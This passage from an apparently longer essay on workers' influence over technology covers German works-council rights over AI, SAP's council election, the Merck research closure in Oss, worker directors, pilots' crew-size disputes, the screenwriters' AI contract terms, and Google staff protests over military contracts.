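The company has to tell the works council about the plan in good time and hand over the necessary documents. It must discuss the effects on staff while the council's objections can still change the plan. The council can ask for any other documents it needs, and its members must keep trade secrets confidential.

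The two sides must meet at least once a month and try seriously to agree. The council would probably accept the assistant itself and bargain over the statistics. It might ask the company to switch off the figures for individuals, let only two administrators read the logs, delete the logs after 30 days and never use them in appraisals. If the company accepts, they sign a works agreement, which binds the company directly. Employees cannot waive their rights under it without the council's approval. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice, but on subjects like this one its terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

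The council may not call a strike. If the talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation committee. The company and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an independent chair, or the labour court appoints one if they can't agree. The members vote first without the chair. If they split evenly, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote, so the side that persuades the chair wins. The committee has to weigh the interests of the business and the employees, and its decision replaces the missing agreement. The losing side has two weeks to argue in the labour court that the committee exceeded its powers.

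The council therefore has no permanent veto, since the panel could allow the statistics for individual programmers if the company showed a good reason for them. Until the panel decides, the company may not use the assistant, and the council can ask a court to stop it if it tries. The company also pays for the panel. A company that wants its new software this quarter has good reason to accept a few limits on data instead of waiting for a decision, since the limits are a small burden.

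### The 2021 changes and the first chatbot ruling

In 2021 the German parliament added artificial intelligence to the act in three places. The best-known change makes it easier for works councils to call in outside experts. A council can normally do so only if it needs one, and companies often dispute the need. A council that has to assess AI no longer has to prove that need. The two sides must still agree on the details, so the employer can still dispute the expert's fee.

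The second change clarified that the duty to inform the council about new working procedures includes the use of AI. Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss already needed the council's consent, and the third change clarified that they still do if AI helps to draft them.

None of these changes gave councils a general right to block AI. Employers still need a council's consent only if the system can monitor staff or affects something else on the act's list, such as health protection. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers to expect the information and consent rules to matter in almost every AI project, but to check each system separately. The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform the council before using a high-risk system at work. However, the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least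 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The Hamburg Labour Court gave the first ruling on workplace chatbots on 16 January 2024. A company had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT through their private accounts. Florian Keßenich's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils when Employees use AI* reports that the company did not need the works council's consent, because it had no access to the accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone. Loschelder (2024), a law firm, adds that the company's guidelines for using AI did not need consent either.

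The employer needs the works council's consent if it provides the chatbot. Loschelder gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which usually comes with the company's office software and lets the employer check how people use it. The result is a little perverse, because a company account with proper controls is usually safer for confidential documents than a private account, which doesn't need consent.

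The Hamburg ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a local labour court, but employers have continued to rely on it. In November 2025 the textile employers' association Südwesttextil treated it as the exception in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), while telling members that AI systems regularly need works council consent because they could in theory monitor staff. Employers and workers now have templates for works agreements on AI. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) sets out the main parts of such an agreement for the digital industry, and HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) is an annotated model from a publicly funded research centre in Bochum. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German union confederation DGB, calls for new and clearer rules on codetermination.

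### SAP's programmers vote against a works council

A German company gets a works council only if someone starts the process of setting one up. SAP, a business software company founded in 1972, went without one for 34 years. By 2006 it was the only company in the DAX 30, Germany's main share index, that had none, according to *A revolution at SAP* (2006).

From 1988, eight employee representatives sat on SAP's supervisory board. They also dealt with dismissals and other matters that a works council would usually handle. Staff elected 100 delegates, who then elected the eight representatives. The arrangement was informal until a contract replaced it in 2003.

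Three SAP employees, all members of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, wanted a works council with rights set by law. They called a staff meeting for 2 March 2006 to choose a committee that would run the election. About 5,600 people came. Eurofound's *Controversy over works council election at SAP* (2006) reports that over 90 percent voted against the proposal and 506 voted for it.

Employees voted under some pressure. Two of the founders, Dietmar Hopp and Hasso Plattner, were still major shareholders and had publicly warned that a council could damage the company's culture, according to IT World Canada's *SAP moves to counter workers' bid for union*. Cornelia Girndt writes in *Die Betriebsratsgründer* (2006) that the main shareholders also threatened to move work elsewhere. But many programmers were probably content with good pay and the representatives they had, and the vote can't distinguish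 them from those who were worried about their jobs.

The result did not prevent a works council, because the law does not require a majority to support one. Three employees, or a union with members in the company, can call the meeting. If the meeting fails to choose an election committee, they can ask a labour court to appoint one. The three went to court and were likely to succeed. On 14 March, before the court ruled, the employee members of the supervisory board announced that they would organise the election themselves. SAP's chief executive, Henning Kagermann, had opposed a council but welcomed their decision, saying that if there had to be one, it should be "representative of the heart of the company".

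On 21 June about 9,000 of SAP's 11,000 German employees were entitled to choose 37 council members.

The head of the German employers' confederation, Dieter Hundt, objected that the law let a small minority force a form of representation on a large majority who preferred another. That fairly describes what happened in March, but the three organisers could only force an election, and staff who distrusted IG Metall were free to vote for candidates who felt the same. The older arrangement also rested on a contract with the company, whereas an employer cannot cancel statutory rights.

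Twenty years later, SAP's staff appear to take the council seriously, though they have not become keen trade unionists. Ten lists won seats in the election of March 2026. According to IG Metall (2026), the list close to the union came first, with 24 percent of the vote and 11 of the 45 seats. Lists with ties to two other unions won 7 more, for a total of 18. The other 27 seats went to groups such as "Team Frischer Wind" (Team Fresh Wind).

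### Tools for staff and products for customers

Other companies use SAP's software to manage pay, purchasing and staff records. German law, like Dutch law, lets SAP's works council limit such a program when SAP uses it on its own staff, but not when SAP sells it to a supermarket chain that ranks cashiers by speed. The cashiers may have their own works council, which can negotiate with the supermarket.

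The works councils at SAP's customers may therefore have more influence over its products than SAP's own council does. Many German companies need their council's consent before they can install a program, which gives a supplier a commercial reason to let customers switch off individual statistics. This influence is limited to what the software records about the people who use it, and doesn't help people outside the company, such as job applicants or shoppers.

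The Works Constitution Act does give councils some access to decisions about products. A company with more than 100 permanent employees must have a finance committee, whose members the works council appoints. The employer must tell the committee about production and investment plans and about changes in the company's objectives, unless doing so would put trade secrets at risk. The committee can discuss these plans but cannot block them.

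Section 92a of the act lets a works council propose ways to protect jobs, including changes to what the company produces and invests in. The employer must discuss the proposals, and if it rejects them in an establishment with more than 100 employees, it must give its reasons in writing. The shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace spent three years trying to get their employer to do this much. But the section doesn't require the employer's reasons to be good, and the proposals must be about jobs. A council would struggle to use it to press the company to drop a profitable product because it harms people outside the company.

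The council's duty to promote environmental protection has a similar limit. The act defines environmental protection in terms of the establishment's own buildings, equipment and working methods, so the duty covers fumes from a car factory but not from the cars it makes.

### Merck announces the end of research in Oss

When a drug company closes a laboratory, it also decides which medicines to stop looking for. The fight over a Dutch research site in 2010 therefore tested whether a works council could influence the direction of research.

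Organon, in the town of Oss, was known for its contraceptive pills. The Dutch chemicals group AkzoNobel sold it to the American company Schering-Plough in 2007, and Merck & Co. took over Schering-Plough in 2009. Merck & Co., called MSD in Europe, is separate from the German drug company Merck.

MSD announced on 8 July 2010 that it would cut 2,175 of its 4,500 jobs in and around Oss. About 1,000 of the cuts were in research and development, which would close completely by early 2011, and women's health research would move to the United States, according to DutchNews' *Over 2,000 jobs go at Organon in Oss, R&D division shut down* (2010). CHEManager's *Merck's Dutch R&D Unit To Keep Some Jobs, Change Focus* (2011) reports that the decision was part of a worldwide plan affecting eight research sites and up to 15,000 jobs.

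MSD had told the works council only shortly before the announcement. The council had the right to advise on closures and could appeal to the court in Amsterdam, but it had no right of consent. The economics minister, Maria van der Hoeven, confirmed this in a written answer to a member of parliament (Ulenbelt and Van der Hoeven, *Vragen van het lid Ulenbelt (SP) aan de ministers van Economische Zaken*, 2010).

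The supervisory board of Organon's Dutch parent company sided with the council. Its support was useful because dismissing a large number of employees legally required the board's approval.

American ownership did not remove these rights either. In *Sorry, is al besloten in het buitenland* (2015), Sjef Stoop, who trains works councils, explains that Dutch law can attribute a decision made at a foreign headquarters to the local director. The director then has to inform the works council and give it room to advise, as if the decision had been made in Oss.

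### The council buys time

The works council went to court on 19 July because MSD had not asked for its advice. MSD replied that it had announced only intentions and would present a full plan in September.

Pharmafile's *Merck averts day in court over Dutch plant closure* (2010) reports that employees meanwhile demonstrated for weeks and threatened to strike. The Dutch prime minister called the head of the American company. On 2 September, the day set for the hearing, MSD postponed its plans until the end of the year and agreed to look for alternatives with the council and the supervisory board. The court moved the hearing to January.

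The parties set up an advisory body that included the council, the unions and the supervisory board. Merck negotiated with a possible buyer, called "Party X" in the documents. Eurofound's *New life-sciences park saves hundreds of research jobs* (2011) identifies Party X as probably the South African company Aspen. In mid-February 2011 Merck ended the talks without consulting the advisory body.

The council, the unions and the supervisory board sued again, this time to make Merck sell. Merck told the judge that selling the unit would cost about $700 million more than closing it, according to Pharmafile's *Merck & Co workers protest job cuts* (2011). On 11 March the judge refused to order a sale but ruled that Merck should have asked for advice before it ended the talks. Eurofound reports that the judge also told Merck to reopen negotiations. In a letter in Tweede Kamer's *Arbeidsmarktbeleid*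 (2011), the new economics minister, Maxime Verhagen, mentions only an order to submit Party X's bid to the advisory body.

The body saw the figures and gave its advice on 30 March. It concluded that Merck would do better to accept the bid than to close the laboratories, and that if Merck refused, it should offer a plan that preserved similar research, production and jobs. Five days later Merck replied that it saw no reason to change its mind about Party X. Merck had now followed the procedure, and Dutch judges give companies that do so a good deal of freedom over their policy.

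But Merck did return to Plan B, an alternative it had dropped when the others sued. In April it offered to keep about half of the research jobs. The works council and the supervisory board voted for the plan in May, according to DutchNews' *Some pharma research work to remain in Oss under compromise* (2011).

### What survived in Oss

Under the final agreement of June 2011, 486 researchers kept their jobs, 100 moved to production and 540 were to leave. Merck also promised €40 million, half the cost of a new science park where the dismissed researchers could start their own companies. The province and the town would pay the other half.

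The work also changed. The new centre would develop formulations of existing compounds, especially for emerging markets, and carry out early clinical research, according to BioCentury's *Merck pharmaceuticals news* (2011). A formulation is the form in which a patient takes a drug, such as a tablet or injection. This work takes skill, and a cheaper or more stable medicine can matter a great deal in a poor country. But the work is different from looking for new drugs, and the women's health research still went to America.

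Even this did not last, because in January 2014 MSD announced that it would cut another 580 jobs at the research centre by the end of 2016. Eurofound's *MSD, Internal restructuring in Netherlands* (2014) records that only 30 research jobs would remain, along with 1,500 in production.

The science park did better, though slowly. In *10 years Pivot Park*, a former Organon employee who helped run the park remembers a "ghost town" of six nearly empty buildings. Pivot Park now reports more than 60 companies and over 1,000 people on the site, so research continues in Oss, mostly for other employers.

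It is uncertain how much of this was due to the works council. The council almost certainly delayed the closure, since MSD put off its plans on the day of the hearing. The delay gave the government time to find money and Merck time to prepare a smaller cut. But the threat of a strike, the supervisory board's power of approval and the prime minister's call also worked against the closure, and the council might have achieved much less without them.

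There is less sign that it influenced which medicines the laboratory worked on. The advisory body asked Merck to preserve research, but its advice, as Verhagen summarised it, named no disease or group of patients. The emphasis on emerging markets came from Merck's own plan. Choosing that plan may have been right for the staff, who faced losing their jobs, but it is evidence of influence over jobs and location, not over the purpose of the research.

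### Worker directors and the chair's second vote

A supervisory board is involved in decisions earlier than a works council. In Germany it appoints, supervises and can dismiss the executives who run the company, and it often has to approve large investments. Companies with more than 500 employees must give workers a third of the board's seats, and those with more than 2,000 must give them half.

The supervisory board of Bayer, the drug and agriculture company, has twenty members, ten representing shareholders and ten representing employees. One employee seat is reserved for managerial staff, and unions can nominate candidates from outside the company, so not all ten employee representatives come from the laboratory or the factory floor.

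Shareholders usually have the final say on the board, even though employees have the same number of seats. Suppose the executives of such a company want to close its antibiotics research and spend the money on cancer drugs, and the board has to approve. All ten employee members vote against the plan, and all ten shareholder members vote for it. The board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair can cast an extra vote, so the closure passes by eleven to ten. The chair nearly always comes from the shareholders' side, because its members can choose the chair themselves if no candidate wins two-thirds of the board's votes. The employee members can therefore win only if they stay united and persuade at least one shareholder member.

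Jäger, Schoefer and Heining note in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2019) that German supervisory boards usually decide unanimously. One reason may be that executives settle objections in advance to avoid an open split. Employee members often sit on the works council too, and some say holding both positions lets them learn about plans earlier. But unanimity also means that workers' representatives vote for controversial products. When Bayer agreed in 2016 to buy Monsanto, the American maker of weedkillers and genetically modified seeds, the companies announced that Bayer's supervisory board had approved the deal unanimously. Outsiders cannot know what the employee members asked for before the vote.

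### What worker directors change

Companies with worker directors differ from others in many ways, so simply comparing the two groups reveals little about the directors' effect. Jäger and colleagues instead studied a 1994 German rule change that created something close to an experiment by exempting most new stock corporations from the requirement to have worker directors. A last-minute political compromise set the cut-off date of 10 August, so founders had almost no time to plan around it. Older companies could not avoid the requirement by registering again.

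The researchers compared companies founded in the two years before and after that date. They checked that the rule had changed the boards. Among smaller listed companies, workers held 29 percent of the seats in the older group and about 3 percent in the newer one. They also looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed, to make sure they were not just measuring the effect of being founded a little earlier.

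| Outcome | Companies with worker directors, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Pay, allowing for differences between workers | Between 0.4 and 2.3 percent higher, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Workers' share of the value the company produces | About 3 percentage points lower in most comparisons, also indistinguishable from zero |
| Value produced per worker | 2 to 8 percent higher |
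| Buildings, machines and other fixed capital | Larger |
| Survival | About half of both groups still existed after 20 years |

The main comparisons rule out the possibility that worker directors raised pay by more than about 4 percent, although a more demanding method could rule out only increases above 8 percent. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that worker directors did not appear to reduce profits or make it harder to raise money.

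Studies of other countries have found similar results. Jäger and Schoefer report small pay increases from Finland's 1991 law, and they cite a 2025 study of large French companies with results similar to the German ones, even though relations between unions and employers are much worse in France. With Shakked Noy, they also examined ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They found no significant effect on wage or productivity growth, but comparisons between whole countries are imprecise and could miss a modest effect.

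Jäger and Schoefer suggest that worker directors change little because shareholders can outvote them, because many European employers already listen to staff informally, and because unions and labour law already deal with many of the same problems. An older German study fits the first explanation. In 1951 coal, iron and steel companies had to give workers as many board seats as shareholders, and Jan Svejnar later estimated that this raised wages in those industries by about 6 percent. He used figures for whole industries, so his estimate is much less reliable than the comparison around 1994.

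None of this research measured what the companies made. A company could switch from medical scanners to missile guidance without any change in its wages, capital or chance of survival, and the data would not show whether its worker directors had fought the switch or voted for it. Finding out would require board minutes, or at least a record of which projects companies dropped and who had objected.

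The German sample is also a poor guide to research laboratories. Most of the companies were small, and fewer than 7 percent of the newer corporations reached 500 employees. The researchers left out companies whose main business was scientific research, because German law exempts organisations with mainly scientific aims from having worker directors. Even a clear finding about innovation would not settle whether worker directors can influence its purpose, since a board could approve more research every year without discussing who might be harmed by it.

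## Airline pilots and screenwriters: highly paid specialists who bargain over technology

American airline pilots and screenwriters have used contracts negotiated by their unions to limit what machines may replace, whereas German and Dutch employees relied mainly on rights granted by their parliaments. Both pilots and screenwriters are well paid, so they test the common belief that well-paid people who can easily change jobs don't unionise. In the late 1950s, 1,500 pilots grounded American Airlines in a dispute partly about who should sit in the third cockpit seat. Time's *Flights Canceled* called their union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the "highest salaried and most intensively trained" in the country.

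Neither profession fits the belief exactly. Pilots earn a lot but are not very mobile. Airlines promote them by seniority, and ALPA never managed to create a national seniority list, so a captain who moves to another airline usually starts again at the bottom. Screenwriters move constantly between productions, but many of them earn much less than the famous ones.

### Who needs a third person in the cockpit?

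From 1948, American rules required airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 to fly with two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

The FAA set only the minimum crew size, and a union contract could require more. Crew size depends on the aircraft's design, but it also determines how many people an airline employs, so unions could bargain over it in a way they can't over the design of most products. In 1970 arbitrators required three crew members on United Airlines' 737s, but a year later another arbitrator allowed two at Aloha Airlines because it flew in good weather and light traffic.

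The weight rule may also have influenced aircraft design. In *Flying the Line Volume II*, a history published by ALPA, Hopkins (2000) reports that the manufacturer Douglas listed the first DC-9 at 78,500 pounds, just under the limit, but that the aircraft that reached Delta Air Lines weighed well over 80,000. He suspects that Douglas was trying to get around the rule but thinks nobody will ever know for sure.

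ALPA wanted three pilots on new jets, but its members were divided. A committee of Delta pilots recommended two for the DC-9 in 1964. After a year of flights, the committee's chairman asked the 75 pilots who flew the aircraft, and only two wanted a third pilot. At United, the pilots' leader expected heavy layoffs among junior pilots when the 737 replaced the larger 727 on many routes. The third person on a 737 had almost nothing to do, and ALPA spent years trying to get airlines to give that person "meaningful duties". Hopkins admits that without a safety argument, the policy would have looked like a demand to pay people for unnecessary work.

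The union tried to enforce its policy anyway. In 1976 it put its branch at Frontier Airlines under trusteeship for agreeing to fly the 737 with two pilots, but the Frontier pilots carried on as before. The next year pilots at Wien Air Alaska began a strike that lasted 653 days, partly over crew size and partly because managers fired junior pilots every year and rehired them, so that they never finished their probation. Wien kept a reduced schedule going with 69 new pilots and about a dozen who crossed the picket line. A presidential board eventually got the 132 strikers their jobs back, but it let Wien fly with two pilots.

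### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9, for a crew of two. ALPA threatened a national walkout. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), the union called it off after an agreement that led to a presidential task force. President Ronald Reagan appointed John McLucas, who ran a satellite business; Fred Drinkwater, a NASA pilot; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the next generation of jets.

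The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) sets out both sides' arguments. ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third crew member added a margin of safety when the work suddenly became too much for two, but they mostly did not claim that two-person aircraft were unsafe. They said that automatic systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted and could add work, and that in crowded skies a third person might spot another aircraft in time. They added that crews also had to deal with company radio calls, noise rules and trouble in the cabin, and that a pilot might fall ill. ALPA conceded that a third person might become unnecessary if these conditions improved.

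The unions also said the FAA's tests did not measure mental workload properly, relied on test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots, and left out the worst cases.

Manufacturers and airlines replied that two-person crews had at least as good a safety record as three-person crews. They argued that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others, so the best way to prevent this was to leave that person out of the cockpit.

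Accident statistics had not settled the matter, because each side had its own. Boeing found that jets with two-person crews were safer. A critic at Western Airlines objected to how Boeing decided which accidents were the crew's fault, and got the opposite result using the official causes. The task force compiled its own figures from scattered and incomplete records. It also held ten days of public hearings, and its members rode in cockpits and tried a simulator of the Boeing 767's systems.

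On 2 July 1981 its members unanimously concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They reached the same view of the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, provided that these passed certification.

### Safety and jobs

The task force was too generous to both sides. It argued that pilots had no interest in forcing needless costs on airlines, because they would lose their jobs if an airline went bankrupt, and that manufacturers had no interest in removing someone who prevented crashes. But the whole airline shares the cost of a third crew member, while most of the benefit goes to the pilot who would otherwise be laid off. An airline that cuts a crew member saves money at once, while any extra accidents may be years away.

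The task force's interviews provide a better reason to think the pilots were sincere. Pilots who were used to flying in crews of three tended to doubt that crews of two were as safe, while those used to crews of two did not. Most pilots could therefore honestly believe, from their own experience, an argument that also protected their jobs.

The panel agreed with ALPA that crews faced too many distractions and that the FAA's methods needed work, but it did not think a third crew member would solve these problems, and ALPA lost its bid for one. The panel recommended faster work on collision-avoidance systems and limits on unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also wanted the FAA to consider adding ordinary airline pilots to its certification teams, and to test how crews coped when several pieces of equipment were out of order.

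The panel was not fully independent. McLucas had once run the FAA, although not when it approved the DC-9-80, and no union had a seat. Tom Ashwood, then ALPA's secretary, later told Hopkins that the result was known in advance and that the union's president, J.J. O'Donnell, had arranged it with his friend Drew Lewis, the transportation secretary. Hopkins gives no documents to support the charge, and Ashwood had wanted to keep fighting. The panel did publish its reasoning, so critics could check it.

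The finding was a serious defeat for ALPA, which did not revive the walkout. United's pilots were especially angry at what they saw as a giveaway. O'Donnell may have been relieved. One of his closest aides said he had never really believed that the DC-9 needed a third person. An outside panel let him drop a demand that many members would otherwise have made him keep.

ALPA later wrote that it agreed to two-pilot crews only after rigorous tests had proved them safe. This account omits the Delta pilots, who had agreed in 1964, and the long strike at Wien.

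A few weeks after the report, air traffic controllers went on strike and said the skies had become unsafe. O'Donnell told reporters his 33,000 members were watching the system and it was safe. That spring, ALPA had told the task force the same system could not keep up with traffic. Both statements could be true, because the FAA had since cut the number of flights. But O'Donnell also knew that most of his members did not want to support the controllers, and calling the system unsafe would have pressured them to do so.

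### From two pilots to one

Airlines and manufacturers are now interested in removing the second pilot, but the law still prohibits this in many places. *Single-pilot airline operations* quotes the British rule, which requires at least two pilots on passenger aircraft above 5,700 kilograms.

There are two main proposals. Under extended minimum crew operations, two pilots would be on board, but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Under single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), which is part of that study, evaluates simulator experiments on the first proposal, including flights on which equipment failed.

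African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the main conclusion, published in June 2025, that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for the first and more modest proposal. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as illness, tiredness, drowsiness and having no colleague to check for mistakes.

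EASA says more research and new technology must come before single-pilot flights, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits would need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. Airbus is expected to continue its research, so the unions will probably have to argue the case again. The international pilots' federation seems to expect this, calling the study a "clear validation" of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict" in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

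ALPA defends the second pilot with much the same arguments it once used for the third. In *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe*, it again cites workload and the danger that a pilot might fall ill, and accuses its opponents of wanting to cut costs. The union still has jobs to protect, and it was wrong, or at least unpersuasive, in 1981. But after the cut from three pilots to two, the remaining pilots could still check each other's work, and one could land if the other collapsed. A lone pilot has neither safeguard unless a machine or someone on the ground provides it. This time the regulator's study also supports the union.

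### How a guild bargains with a whole industry

A screenwriter may work for Disney in the spring and Netflix in the autumn, then be out of work for the winter, so a union contract with one studio would be of little use to her. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), made up of an eastern and a western union, therefore negotiates with many employers at once. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers signs the agreement for a long list of companies (WGA, 2026).

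This agreement sets minimum terms for every company on the list. If a studio hires the writer to replace nearly all of an existing screenplay for a big-budget film, and her contract calls this a page-one rewrite, the studio has had to pay her at least $57,500 since May 2026. Individual contracts can offer better terms, so if she is famous, her agent can ask for a million. Her next employer must meet the same minimum, even if her last film failed. Stars therefore lose no bargaining power by belonging to the guild, and beginners don't have to compete by working for less than the minimum.

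Writers can also keep their health insurance when they change employers. Companies pay a percentage of each writer's earnings into a shared fund. A writer now has to earn nearly $190,000 a year for these contributions to cover the average cost of her insurance, but she qualifies with $46,759, so the contributions for higher earners help to cover the difference. In good years writers collect points, which they can use to stay insured in years when they earn too little to qualify. Ten points have been enough for a year of cover.

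This benefit is becoming less generous. From 2027, a writer must earn $200,000 in a year to get even one point, and ten points will cover only two full quarters of the main plan (WGA, 2026). The fund was in trouble because medical costs had risen and there were fewer jobs. Sharing costs across an industry protects writers when one studio cuts back, but can't fully protect them when the whole industry cuts back.

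### The AI terms of 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the writers went on strike for 148 days, according to DLA Piper's *Inside the WGA and AMPTP collective bargaining agreement* (2023). They wanted limits on AI as well as better pay and residuals, the payments writers receive when a company reuses their work.

The contract the screenwriters won did not recognise AI as a writer. If a studio had a chatbot produce a draft and hired someone to rewrite it, the rewriter counted as the first writer, so the studio could not use the draft to reduce her fee or credit. Studios had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. Writers could use AI themselves if the company agreed, but the company could not make them use it. Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* (2023) reprinted the guild's summary of the deal, but its headline overstated the restrictions.

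The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck that year, for 118 days. Its contract required producers to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica of them, and to pay for its use. Producers who wanted to use a wholly artificial performer in a human role had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The two unions protected different things because AI threatened their members differently. A digital replica uses an actor's recognisable face or voice, while a model trained on thousands of scripts may not obviously copy any one of them.

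In 2023 the writers' guild left open whether companies could train AI on its members' scripts, reserving only the right to argue that they could not. The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps the earlier protections and requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including whether writers should be paid.

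As the WGA summary describes it, this clause gives the guild information and limited consultation, but no right of consent. It also covers only licences, so most training of AI models falls outside it. Developers have collected text from the internet and other sources without a licence from a studio, and the guild has no contract with these developers. A studio that trained a model for its own use might not have to notify the guild either.

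KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reports that the writers reached the 2026 deal after less than a month of talks. The 2023 strike probably made the studios more willing to settle. But the shortage of work made another strike riskier for writers, and their health fund urgently needed money. The companies agreed to contribute an extra $280 million to the fund over four years. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) describes the deal as mostly about health insurance, with a few new AI protections.

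### What AI researchers lack

Pilots and screenwriters show that well-paid people can form effective unions, but their unions have several advantages that AI researchers mostly lack.

An industry-wide contract prevents one employer from gaining an advantage by offering worse terms. Pilots had no such contract. ALPA negotiated with each airline separately and used each gain as a model for the next contract. This worked while the government regulated fares and airlines could pass their costs on to passengers. After deregulation in 1978, concessions spread in the same way. In 1981 United's pilots agreed to fly more hours, and American's managers used this to press for concessions from their own pilots, who had left ALPA in 1963. In 1983 American's pilots accepted a contract that paid new recruits about half as much as existing pilots. Pilots have since built links between companies, and ALPA's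 *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) describes coalitions that match the three global airline alliances. AI researchers have no contract that covers several labs, so if staff at one lab won a limit on what it builds, a competitor could still do the work.

Portable benefits give writers a reason to care about the guild even when they are about to change employers. AI researchers, by contrast, often have unvested equity, which ties them to one company and rises in value as that company succeeds.

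Minimum pay is also less useful to AI researchers than to screenwriters. A guild can promise a young screenwriter a higher fee than she could get alone, but a researcher whom several labs want to hire already earns far more than any likely minimum. A guild for AI researchers would have to offer something else, such as a minimum standard for safety testing or a right to refuse certain projects. The legal structure could be similar, with a minimum for everyone and freedom to negotiate more, but people may be less willing to strike for a colleague's right to refuse a project than for their own pay.

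A strike must also be costly to the employer. When pilots stop work, flights stop the same day and the airline can't sell those seats later. A writers' strike takes longer to hurt studios because they have finished scripts and films, which is one reason the 2023 strike lasted nearly five months. A strike by AI researchers would probably also be slow to hurt the lab, since customers could keep using existing models. It might hurt the lab sooner if a competitor was about to release a better model.

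Finally, pilots and writers benefit from control over who may do the work or who gets credit for it. Pilots need a licence from the state, so an airline can't legally replace a striking captain with someone who has none. This did not protect the Wien strikers, because there were other qualified pilots to hire. The writers' guild has more direct control: when writers disagree about who wrote a film, fellow members decide who gets screen credit, which affects future work and residuals. AI researchers need no licence, and their employers can decide which research to publish. American law also does not require a qualified researcher to approve a model before its release, so if a lab's researchers refuse, it can ask someone else.

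## Google from the 2018 Maven petition to the 2026 DeepMind union campaign

In 2018, Google employees objected to a military project and got the company to give it up within about three months, although they had no union contract and no professional licence to withhold. In 2026, Google signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon despite employees' objections. Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, are now trying to win bargaining rights in Britain.

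### Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software to pick out objects such as vehicles in the footage. Most Google employees learned of this only in early 2018, when colleagues spread the news internally and the press then reported it.

About 4,000 employees signed a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. That was nearly 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They asked him to cancel Maven and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, though it kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019.

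A week after the announcement, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as former DeepMind scientist Alex Turner (2026) recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google kept the right to work with armed forces in other ways, such as on cybersecurity. That October it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Google gave the principles as one reason, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

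The Maven protesters had the advantage of acting early, before military customers mattered much to Google. The Next Web argues that the protest succeeded because Maven was worth only a few million dollars, which an advertising company could easily do without. This is only partly right, because internal emails that journalists obtained in 2018 suggested the work might grow to $250 million a year.

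The petition had much less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other companies. The US military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

### Protests, dismissals and the end of the weapons pledge

On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees around the world walked out over how the company handled sexual harassment. The *New York Times* had reported that Google gave a senior executive $90 million when he left, even though the company had found an accusation against him credible. Within about a week, Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration. The organisers had also asked for an employee representative on the board, which would have given staff a small say over the company's direction, but Google did not add one.

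In January 2021, a little over 200 workers launched the Alphabet Workers Union with the help of the Communications Workers of America. This minority union accepts contractors as well as direct employees. Its members can campaign on any subject, including military contracts, but Google has no duty to answer them. In 2023, the union won a formal election among YouTube Music contractors in Texas by 41 to 0. Google refused to bargain, saying that another company employed the contractors, and their contract ended the next year.

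Google also became less tolerant of protest. In 2021 it had signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which it and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract does not let the companies deny service to particular government bodies. Google says the work is not directed at classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to protest against Nimbus. Google dismissed 28 people, and more soon afterwards, saying they had disrupted their colleagues' work. The occupation was harder to ignore than a petition, but it also gave managers grounds for dismissal.

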